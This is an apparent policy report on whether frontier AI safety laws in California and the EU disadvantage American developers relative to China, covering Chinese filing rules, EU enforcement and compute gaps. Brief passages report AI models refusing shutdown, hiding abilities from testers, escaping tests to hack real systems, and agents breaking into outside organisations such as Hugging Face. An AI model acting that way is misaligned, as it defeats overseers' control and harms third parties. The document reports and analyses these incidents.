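One measure, the average gap between models that take the lead on benchmarks, did lengthen after SB 53 took effect. Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4*, a compilation of release trackers, shows the gap falling from 147 days at the end of 2024 to 16 at the end of 2025, then rising to 28 by July 2026. An opponent of the law could cite that rise, but the average covers only five records at a time, and the gap was more than five times as long at the end of 2024, before any of these duties applied.

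Frequent releases can make progress look faster than it is, since a company can split one large improvement into several small updates. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* adjusts for this in one of its methods.

### Why the dates prove little

The time between releases would barely reflect a rule that delays every model by the same amount. Suppose a company releases a model every 40 days and a new rule holds each one back by two weeks while research continues. The first interval after the rule grows to 54 days, but later intervals return to 40 because each model is equally late. The public would get every model two weeks late, and the average interval would hardly change. Intervals stay longer only if the rule also delays work on the next model.

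Small delays to research would be hard to detect as well. Suppose the intervals between releases vary around their 40-day average with a standard deviation of 20 days, and a rule adds three days to the average. A standard statistical test would need about 700 releases before the rule and 700 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. One company would take more than 75 years to produce 700 releases. If the rule added two weeks to every interval, 32 releases before and 32 after would be enough, and five companies could produce 32 in less than a year. The figures above therefore count somewhat against a large slowdown, but they can't rule out a small one.

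Other changes could hide even a large slowdown. Developers got more chips and better coding tools, and competition intensified. They also had safety frameworks before the laws required them, so comparing the periods before and after the laws would miss some of the frameworks' effect. SB 53 covered all the largest American developers on the same day, which leaves none of them as a comparison group. Chinese developers were outside the law, but they had far fewer chips, so they are a poor comparison too.

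The rules are also very new. Bengio and colleagues published their report in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect, and wrote that most risk management was still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions were beginning to turn some practices into law. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The same shortage of evidence affects claims about the cost of the rules.

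Researchers could get a better answer by extending GovAI's data beyond August 2026 and sorting each company's models by training compute. The GDPR applies to models on both sides of 10^25 FLOP, so if the threshold duties cause delays, the gap between American and European launches should grow for the larger models but not for the smaller ones. This comparison would still miss delays where a company held a model back everywhere until it was ready for Europe, or where California's law delayed a launch worldwide.

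Finding those delays would require internal records of when each step before a launch finished. If the transparency report is ready on day 12, the safety tests end on day 20 and the servers are ready on day 25, the report hasn't delayed the launch. But if everything else is ready on day 20 and the company's lawyers don't approve the report until day 34, the law has delayed the launch by two weeks. Developers have these records, and those who say the rules slow them down could publish the dates.

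## What does China require of its own AI developers?

Chinese developers need government clearance before they launch a chatbot or similar service for the public, which neither the American state laws nor the EU's threshold duties require. They must also screen their training data, test the model on thousands of sensitive questions and label what it produces. On these points they carry a heavier burden than their American and European competitors, although the argument that safety rules favour China assumes they carry a lighter one. But China's binding rules mostly control content, and they don't require a plan for catastrophic risk like the one California requires.

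### Who has to file

The central rule is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued in 2023. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) explains that under Article 17, providers whose models could influence public opinion or mobilise people must register the model and pass a security assessment before release. The test is broad, because almost any popular chatbot could influence opinion.

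China doesn't use training compute to decide which AI developers need clearance. Even a start-up's small chatbot can need it. Article 2 of China's generative AI measures exempts companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI but don't offer it to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a very large model and use it in-house without filing anything. California's SB 53 has no such exemption and requires large developers to manage the risks of models they use only internally.

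The CAC had already required filings for other technologies. Providers of influential recommendation algorithms have had to file since March 2022, and providers of deepfakes, synthetic voices and similar content since January 2023, according to a survey of China's AI rules by Xie, Ren and Zhou (2026) of the law firm Han Kun.

### What the tests involve

The provider asks the model thousands of questions on subjects such as "incitement to subvert state power" and age discrimination. According to Sheehan, the model must answer at least 90% of them in a way the authorities consider correct. The provider must screen its training data in a similar way.

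More broadly, Article 4 of the measures requires providers to show that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination, respect people's rights and are reasonably transparent and reliable. A national standard from April 2025, GB/T 45654-2025, sets concrete criteria for these aims, covering 31 kinds of risk. It is formally a recommendation, but it specifies what the assessment should check, from data collection to monitoring after launch.

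A 90% pass mark makes some sense for rules about content, because a chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about politics one time in ten is only a nuisance to the government. The same pass mark would be too low for a test of whether a chatbot helps people make biological weapons, since giving working instructions one time in ten would be a disaster.

If an app simply calls another company's model that has already been through filing, its provider has an easier route and only needs to register with the local branch of the CAC. Whether it files or registers, the provider must tell users which model the app uses and display the filing or registration number.

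### How many services have filed, and how long it takes

By October 31, 2026, providers had completed 1,245 filings and 955 of the simpler registrations, according to the CAC's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services, September to October 2026* (2026). The pace is increasing. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) gives a total of 748 filings by the end of 2025, 446 of them from that year:

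| Period | New filings | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 37 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 50 |
| September and October 2026 alone | 133 | 67 |

Very few of these services can run on models above the Western thresholds. Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 included only four Chinese models over 10^25 FLOP. A compute threshold would therefore exempt most of the companies that go through filing.

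The CAC's announcement omits waiting times and the number of applications it turned down. A regulator that clears 67 services a month could take three weeks or six months to review each one. In the best available account, Sheehan writes that after the 2023 measures took effect, some companies waited several months for an answer, while others read the requirements and moved from generative AI to industrial uses of AI. He believes enforcement has since become much more streamlined because officials learned about the technology from years of meetings with companies. The rising number of filings fits that account, though growth in the number of applicants could also explain it.

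### Labels, companion apps and fines

*China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) summarises the main rules China has added since 2023. Since September 1, 2025, providers have had to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and the labels must stay in place when someone downloads the file. Platforms must check uploads for hidden labels and add a warning to anything they suspect is AI-generated.

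Mills reports that in April 2026 the CAC told local authorities to act against three popular apps, Jianying, Maoxiang and Jimeng AI, that had broken the labelling rules. The authorities issued warnings and ordered the companies to correct the problem. Measures on human-like companion apps followed on July 15. They require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI and prohibit offering virtual intimate relationships to minors.

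An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, raised the maximum fine for serious violations to 10 million yuan, or about $1.5 million. This is close to California's limit of $1 million per violation and much less than Europe's 3% of turnover. For a Chinese company about to launch a product, a refusal or long delay in approval could cost far more than the fine.

### Guidance on catastrophic risk

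China's main document on the dangers that concern Western lawmakers is not binding. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) on September 14, the third version in three years. The committee describes models that refuse orders to shut down, hide their abilities from testers, or break out of a test and hack real systems to improve their scores. The last of these closely resembles what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face that summer. TC260 wants people to keep control of AI, but it also calls innovation the "primary task".

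The committee criticises open-weight models because users can remove or bypass the safeguards and the developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticises closed models because they are hard for outsiders to audit and users cannot adjust their rules. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that the spread of open models had already influenced the previous version of the framework.

Companies still have a reason to follow the guidance. The legal scholar Wen Yuheng told the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company.

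Zhang and colleagues also describe voluntary promises by Chinese developers. In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, pledged to assess their models before release and keep testing them afterwards. An update in July 2025 added a promise to assess how people might misuse AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed. That month the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a model framework for developers. It sets "yellow lines", at which developers should take extra precautions, and "red lines", which can stop a model's development or release.

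These promises resemble the policies American laboratories had before SB 53, but outsiders have less to check. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues conclude that China's existing rules mainly target harmful content and security problems, and they want China to make frontier developers adopt safety frameworks and test for catastrophic risks.

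It is hard to tell how soon Beijing might do this. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. But the newsletter *AI Safety in China* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

### Limits on sending models abroad

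Chinese officials have also considered restricting foreign access to the country's best models. In July 2026 the Ministry of Commerce discussed the idea with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, according to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026). The talks covered both open and closed models, including some not yet released.

The formal proposal, published on October 16 by the Ministry of Commerce (2026) and the science ministry, was milder. It would add 23 AI technologies to China's list of prohibited and restricted exports, and was open for comment until November 15. An interim rule took effect immediately and applies until the new list is in force. It requires companies to register before they sell a listed technology abroad, license it for use there or transfer control of it to a foreign owner.

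The outright bans are fairly narrow. They would cover the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). They would also cover technology for generating malicious code with AI. For other models, the treatment depends on how foreigners get access. Xie and Huang (2026), of the state news agency Xinhua, reported the ministry's explanation:

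| How the technology reaches foreign users | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| It is already public through an open release or a scientific paper | No export control |
| The developer releases it as open source | Automatic licence, granted more or less on application |
| Users reach a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | No export control |
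| The developer installs a restricted model on computers abroad | Licence required; automatic in lower-risk cases, such as the developer's own overseas cloud |

Under these terms, DeepSeek and Moonshot could keep publishing their models' weights with little delay. Some Chinese scholars wanted stricter rules. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) describes a proposal to let developers release basic models after a simple filing, subject frontier models to security assessments and real export controls, and keep the most sensitive models closed. It also explains that Beijing has been reluctant to restrict open weights because developers around the world improve the models and Chinese chipmakers can adapt their hardware to them.

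### How the burden compares

The rules differ in whom they cover and what they are for, as well as in how demanding they are:

| | China's filing regime | California SB 53 | EU duties on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A public service that could influence opinion or mobilise people | Over 10^26 operations; most duties also require over $500 million in revenue | Presumed above 10^25 FLOP |
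| Timing | Mostly before launch | At release and throughout the year, including for in-house use | Throughout the model's life |
| Government clearance before release | Required | Not required | Not required, though the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |
| Main purpose | Control of content, along with fairness and users' rights | Prevention of catastrophic harm | Prevention of large-scale harm, including to rights |

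China's regime is the most intrusive of the three for a company with a finished chatbot. A Californian developer can release a model the same day it publishes its transparency report, while a Chinese developer must first wait for regulators to respond.

However, SB 53 and the EU rules both require more of a laboratory whose model has dangerous abilities than China's binding rules do, although China also requires companies to report incidents. So whether China regulates AI more heavily depends partly on the risk in question.

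### Sheehan's argument

In June 2026 Sheehan argued that "AI competition and regulation are not incompatible", using China's record to answer the warning that regulation would put the United States behind. China had issued more than half a dozen binding national rules on AI. When the generative AI measures took effect in 2023, its best models were well behind the American ones, and the gap looked likely to grow. Instead, Chinese companies produced models that could compete on ability and were more efficient.

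He does not think regulation caused the catch-up, and he doesn't want Washington to copy Beijing. He thinks talent, capital and computing power matter far more than policy. But he gives some credit to China's approach to regulation, in which officials issue narrow rules quickly, revise them often and leave many details to technical standards that companies help write.

China's progress under its filing regime is good evidence against the view that heavy regulation is bound to ruin a country's AI industry. But opponents of SB 53 can rely on a weaker claim, that the rules slow American laboratories down, and China's record is compatible with that. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Chinese developers went from 18 months behind to six, and that the filing regime delayed them by three months. They would have caught up a great deal, yet without the regime they would be only three months behind.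 Nobody knows how long the real delay is, because there is no unregulated China to compare with.

Sheehan's own evidence shows that China's rules held some companies back, since some waited for months and others left the field. Looking only at the Chinese companies that now compete with OpenAI and Anthropic understates this harm, because those are the ones that got through. However, the companies waited because they needed official clearance, which the American laws do not require. The delays are therefore better evidence against licensing AI models than against making developers publish a safety framework.

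The timing of the Chinese rules also helps explain how both things could happen at once. A laboratory waiting for permission to launch one model can keep training the next, because research needs no filing. Screening the data may slow training a little, but the rest of the process mainly delays the public release. China's experience is therefore a reasonable guide to duties that apply at release, such as California's transparency report, but a much weaker guide to a rule that would stop a laboratory from training a model or using it for research.

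Content rules present a similar difficulty. A developer can filter its data and train the model to avoid certain political answers without necessarily making it worse at mathematics or programming, whereas rules on catastrophic risk concern some of the abilities that make a model valuable. A model that excels at finding software flaws, for example, is useful to both a company's security team and a criminal. If its developer has to weaken or withhold it, the developer could lose much more than it would by answering a few thousand questions. Sheehan is right that China's vetting before release is more burdensome than anything in Trump's executive order, but that vetting doesn't show how much a developer would lose by weakening or withholding a model.

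State support is another possible explanation. Under a 2026 notice, Shanghai's Commission of Economy and Informatization offers AI companies subsidies for renting computing power, using other companies' models and buying training data. These subsidies could offset some compliance costs. State support is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Chinese developers still had much less capital and computing power than their American rivals.

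Cheung and Wang quote two prominent Chinese developers who also doubt that the gap has closed as much as Sheehan suggests. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, said in January 2026 that the gap with American models might not have narrowed at all. In May, DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. However, Liang may have had reason to stress the shortage to people who could pay for more chips, and in DeepSeek's own tests, its V4-Pro model was only three to six months behind in reasoning.

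Sheehan accepts that American companies regained some of their advantage in the year before he wrote, which he attributes to their money and computing power. Europe's threshold duties and SB 53 both took effect during that year. An American defender of those laws could therefore apply Sheehan's argument to the United States too, but it would have the same weakness, since nobody knows how far ahead the companies would have been without the laws.

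## Do the EU's rules fall on Chinese providers as they do on American ones?

The EU's AI Act applies to Chinese and American developers on the same terms, but American companies have done much more to comply, and the only companies the European Commission has publicly said it is questioning about safety are American. This may be because many American developers have offices, customers and money in Europe, while some of the best-known Chinese ones have very little there.

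### Whom the Act covers

As Stan explains, the Act binds any provider that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters. Giving a model away counts as offering it, so DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't exempt just because people can download their models for free. A provider outside the EU must also appoint a representative there to keep the model's documents and answer the regulator's questions, though the provider must still pay any fine.

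The Act gives some relief to open-source models, but withdraws most of it when a model enters the systemic-risk class:

| Duty | Open-source model below the systemic-risk class | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|
| Technical documents for regulators and business customers | Exempt | Required |
| Representative in the EU, if the provider is elsewhere | Exempt | Required |
| Copyright policy and public summary of training data | Required | Required |
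| Model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | Not required | Required |

Moonshot's K3 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro were probably trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so they would have all the duties in the right-hand column. But the Commission relies first on the provider to report that it has crossed the threshold, and Moonshot hasn't published enough for outsiders to check. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold, which could bring in a very efficient Chinese model. The law firm Pinsent Masons lists the number of parameters, the training data and the number of registered users among the criteria for designation.

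According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, providers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 both qualify for this later deadline, but K3 and V4-Pro came out too late.

### When a European company downloads Chinese weights

A European company that downloads K3 and runs it on its own servers doesn't take over Moonshot's duties as the provider. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, makes the same point about companies that build products on Claude or GPT through an API. The European company must still follow the rules on how AI is used, which are the same for an American model. For example, it must tell customers when they are talking to a chatbot, and from December 2027 a bank that uses the model to score borrowers will have to meet the high-risk rules.

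Retraining the model can change this. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a company generally becomes the provider of a modified model if its changes use more than a third as much compute as the original training. For V4-Pro, a third of the compute for pre-training alone is about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP, which would cost roughly $4.5 million on chips rented at $2 an hour each. Most companies that adapt a model to their own documents spend far less.

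The guidelines make another exception when a developer clearly forbids the use of its model in the EU. If a European company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company counts as the model's provider. A Chinese developer could therefore pass its duties on to its European customers by forbidding EU use in its licence, though it would lose the more cautious of them.

Downloaded weights also make the Commission's strongest power less useful. Anthropic can cut off access to a closed model within hours, as it did under the American order in June 2026. Moonshot could stop distributing K3, but it couldn't delete the copies European companies already have. The same is true of any open-weight model, including American ones.

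### Who signed the Code of Practice

No Chinese developer has signed the code of practice for general-purpose models, a voluntary guide companies can follow to show they comply with the Act. Independent experts drafted the code, and the European Commission published it in July 2025. The Commission's official list, in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, includes 21 companies that signed the whole code, among them Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and France's Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers systemic risk, and Meta did not sign any of the code.

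Staying out of the code doesn't remove any duty, and it should bring more scrutiny. Christoph (2026) writes in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that companies outside the code can expect more requests for information and will have to give more detailed answers. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected smaller fines. The US government objected that the Commission was forcing American companies to sign. But if the Commission follows its own policy, it will ask more of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Meta, which haven't signed, than of OpenAI, which has.

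The EU has another voluntary code, from 2026, on labelling AI-generated content. The European Commission counted more than 180 signatories that August. The code covers chatbots and image generators regardless of how much compute was used to train their models, so it does not affect the threshold duties. According to Zhang Ying (2026) in Internet Law Review, Chinese model developers did not sign this code either, and Lenovo is the only Chinese company named as a signatory.

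Zhang suggests that Chinese developers were wary of promoting their open models in Europe because Beijing might respond by restricting exports. That worry was plausible in August but has been less so since October, when China proposed to license open releases more or less automatically.

### The AI Office's first questions

The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of systemic-risk models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55. His firm acts as a representative for model providers, so he knows the process from the companies' side.

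Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told Euractiv what the office had asked developers (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). It wanted to know how they stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety advice, and how they monitor a model after its public release. The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Virkkunen said the copyright questions went to developers that hadn't published a training-data summary or hadn't answered informal requests.

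It isn't publicly known whether any Chinese provider received a request. The Commission declined to name the recipients, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reports a spokesman saying they were in the United States, Europe and Asia, but the Asian recipients could be in Japan or South Korea rather than China.

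Still, it would be surprising if the office had left Chinese companies out, because several of them fit Virkkunen's description. The AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), an audit of the training-data summaries published on August 7, found a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax. It found none from DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent, Xiaomi or Huawei, all of which had recently released models.

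The audit is the best available evidence that American companies comply more, though it covers a duty that applies both above and below the threshold. An earlier check, Tech Policy Press' *How Big AI Developers Are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, had found no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI either. By August 2026 all three had published at least one, but the quality was poor. The AI Accountability Lab gave most summaries a C for transparency, and none of the providers listed the websites they had crawled.

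### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission has put its public pressure on two American companies. In October Virkkunen said that the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, whose agents had broken into outside organisations during tests that summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) records that in November the office asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed.

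These requests followed particular incidents, so they are weak evidence of bias against American companies. No Chinese model is publicly known to have caused a comparable incident in Europe. The Commission also may not have the power to punish the American companies. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing, since the Act generally exempts testing before release.

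European officials do examine Chinese models. An internal document showed the AI Office closely monitoring DeepSeek over concerns such as state surveillance and military use, according to MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* that the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are testing Chinese open-weight models alongside American and European ones. The two bodies can do this without the developers' help because anyone can download the weights.

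By early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a fine against any provider under these rules, or an order to restrict or withdraw a model. In November, a group of campaigners, researchers and members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders to go beyond asking questions and to strengthen the EU's ability to check providers' claims about themselves, including how much compute they used.

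The staff shortage makes that difficult. The unit with the new powers had 36 people in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) cites a later New York Times count of about 40, little more than one person for each company that received a request in August. Christoph cites a recommendation that the EU have at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030. With so few staff, the office will be tempted to concentrate on companies that respond to its requests.

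The fines could be severe for a company that has to pay them. The maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and it also applies to giving false answers and to refusing the Commission access to a model. A Chinese start-up with €100 million in turnover could therefore be fined up to 15% of its turnover, compared with 3% for a large American company.

### ITIF's figures

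The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, argued in May 2026 that foreign digital rules weaken American companies and help Chinese ones. ITIF's *Foreign Regulations Are Undermining Western AI Competitiveness and Benefiting China* makes the case mostly with figures from two laws that have no compute threshold:

| ITIF's figure | Law | Whom the law covers |
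|---|---|---|
| Five American companies are "gatekeepers", against one Chinese service | Digital Markets Act | Very large online platforms with many European users |
| Meta dedicated 590,000 engineering hours to compliance | Digital Markets Act | Same |
| American companies have paid 83% of all fines | GDPR | Anyone handling the personal data of people in the EU |
| Fines can reach 7% of worldwide revenue | AI Act | Companies that break its bans on certain uses; the limit for model providers is 3% |

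The Digital Markets Act does fall mainly on American companies. The Commission presumes that a platform is a gatekeeper if its owner has a yearly EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion or a market value of at least €75 billion, and the platform has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Few Chinese services have that many users in Europe. A start-up like DeepSeek could train the world's best model and still not be covered by the Act.

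Meta's 590,000 hours are also a real cost. ITIF equates them to a year's work by 355 engineers, which would cost about $178 million at $500,000 per engineer. That is more than eight times the $21.6 million that all four frontier AI laws cost Anthropic in the worked example. But Meta's engineers were working on duties that apply to big platforms, so we can infer almost nothing from the figure about what it costs to test a model and report incidents.

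The 83% is harder to interpret. ITIF compares it with the American share of the EU's imports of information and communications services, which is 10%. It would be better to compare it with the share of Europeans' personal data that American companies handle, which is probably far higher than 10%. Chinese companies aren't exempt. In May 2025 Ireland's data protection regulator fined TikTok, which the Chinese company ByteDance owns, €530 million.

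Chinese companies must get government clearance at home before they launch a public chatbot, which Europe doesn't require. This counts against ITIF's claim, also made in its report, that Chinese competitors face no comparable burden at home. ITIF's broader point is that a rule can be neutral on paper and still fall mostly on Americans. Whether that is true of the AI Act is a separate question.

### Could Europe make a distant company pay?

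DeepSeek's disputes with European privacy regulators are the closest precedent. When Italy's regulator questioned the company in early 2025, DeepSeek replied that EU law did not apply to it (Christakis and Raj, 2026, *DeepSeek One Year Later*). Berlin's regulator then asked DeepSeek to leave the German market, and the company refused (Pulse-Z, *Berlin pushes back*). DeepSeek had no European office, so the regulator reported the app to Apple and Google as unlawful.

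EU regulators can enforce rules much more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. Most of the largest American companies have their European operations in Ireland, as Humphries noted in a Reuters report on an Irish inquiry into DeepSeek. DeepSeek has not designated a headquarters there. A regulator that fines a company with European subsidiaries and contracts can expect to collect. To collect from a Chinese company with neither, it would probably need help from Chinese courts or officials, who have little reason to give it.

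This difference can change whether obeying the law is cheaper than ignoring it. Suppose a developer that ignores the duties has a 50% chance of a €15 million fine. If the Commission could always collect, the developer's expected loss would be €7.5 million, several times the €1.41 million that The Future Society estimates it would cost to comply with the draft European rules. If the Commission could collect only one time in ten, the expected loss would be €750,000, and ignoring the law would be cheaper. These probabilities are invented, but weak enforcement of the AI Act could create the asymmetry that ITIF describes.

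Some Chinese developers would be easier to fine than DeepSeek because they do business in Europe. Alibaba sells cloud computing there, and ByteDance runs TikTok. Alibaba's revenue is roughly $140 billion a year, so a 3% fine could exceed $4 billion, about twice the maximum for Anthropic, if the Commission counted the whole group's revenue. Christoph notes that the Commission has already pursued both companies under the Digital Services Act, a separate EU law for large platforms, by opening proceedings against TikTok and Alibaba's shopping site, AliExpress. An American start-up with no European assets would be as hard to fine as DeepSeek.

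The AI Act has one advantage over privacy law. The AI Office alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so a provider can't benefit from disagreements among 27 national regulators. The office could also put pressure on a hosted service, because European businesses may be unwilling to buy from a provider that the Commission has ordered off the market. It has much less influence over weights already on European servers.

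Weak enforcement against Chinese developers would save them money without raising American companies' costs. For a developer as frugal as DeepSeek, the saving could be noticeable. Renting chips for V4-Pro's pre-training would cost about $13 million at $2 per chip-hour, and a saving of €1.41 million is more than a tenth of that. But a laboratory spends far more on salaries and experiments than on its final training run, and an extra million or two would not speed up its work by months.

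If the Commission ordered an American company to withdraw a model, the company could lose far more European business than a Chinese developer would under the same order. The American company's customers could switch to a Chinese open-weight model within days, and the Commission would struggle to stop them even if the Chinese developer had ignored the same duties.

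## How much do chips, capital and talent matter by comparison?

In 2026 the best Chinese models were roughly three to eight months behind the best American ones, depending on the test and the date. The difference in computing power is probably the main reason, and Washington can change that difference far more through chip export decisions than by regulating American laboratories. Together, all four frontier AI laws might cost Anthropic $21.6 million a year. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent about 1,200 advanced chips for a year, while the debate over exports to China concerns millions.

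### How far behind are Chinese models?

The shortest recent estimate of China's lag is about three months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that puts models from different years on one scale. On December 3, the leading Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. By December, the best American model on public sale, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

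Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a gap about twice as long for hacking and related skills alone. Government testers have also published estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4-Pro in April and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in July. Its British counterpart, UK AISI, covered both models in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Epoch AI also keeps a general index.

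| Source | Chinese or open-weight model | Abilities tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Leading open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 on average |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 |
| CAISI | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Cybersecurity | About 4 |
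| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

Some of the spread in the estimates comes from when they were made. When Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on November 4, the gap by Raschka's measure was 64 days. It grew to 93 by December 3 because 29 days had passed without a better Chinese open-weight model. An estimate made just after a Chinese release will therefore look more alarming to Americans than one made just before.

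The choice of tests matters more. V4-Pro matched two-month-old American models in DeepSeek's own results, but in CAISI's tests it matched OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months old. On GPQA-Diamond, a public set of science questions, V4-Pro scored 90% against 96% for the best American model, GPT-5.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, it scored 44% against 78%. Developers can tune a model to well-known tests, even unintentionally, so the unpublished test is probably the better guide. CAISI also committed to its set of tests before it saw the results.

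To combine the tests, CAISI borrowed a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

On an ability scale where every 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, V4-Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds about 14 times better. On a task that V4-Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time. An eight-month gap is substantial on hard tasks, even when both models get nearly full marks on easy ones.

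A general score can also hide a serious weakness. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a test with 41 flaws in the software behind Google's Chrome browser. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the leading American models did so for an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the American models.

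Raschka notes that the laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the real gap could be longer. The amount of progress made in a month also changes over time. Mowshowitz put K3 at least four months behind, and probably six, and remarked that the months were "denser now" than they used to be.

### Chips and data centres

Analysts compare chips of different makes by converting them to equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip released in 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calculates a chip's "H100-equivalents" by dividing its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic by the H100's. This measure is rough because a chip with a high peak speed may have slow memory or poor software.

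Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of China's largest for AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that it has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) calculate from satellite images that this is roughly 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Tennessee. They expect Horinger to stay far behind until at least 2028.

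Horinger is still large enough to train a model over the American threshold. If each H100-equivalent performed 400 trillion useful operations a second, the site could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about five weeks. But a run of 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP, the size the trend in frontier training would predict for mid-2026, would take Horinger almost two and a half years, compared with about two months for Colossus 2.

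Estimates of national totals are less certain. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in the AI supercomputers it tracked and China about 15%, a ratio of five to one. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said China had 5% of America's computing power, which would be a ratio of twenty to one. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses its computing power without requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, or a similar measure.

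China can't easily make up the shortage at home. Somala and Bye (2026) estimate in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that Nvidia produces about 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, because Huawei makes fewer chips and each is slower. High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, is a particular bottleneck. Epoch AI's longer report on Huawei projects that Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, as Chinese factories increase production. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte of memory should grow from nearly three times to nine.

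Multiplying those figures gives Nvidia an advantage of roughly 200 times in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Both are much larger than the other estimate of 25 times, perhaps because the two estimates treat stockpiled foreign memory differently. Even at 25 times, Huawei's output would be 4% of Nvidia's.

### Rented and smuggled chips

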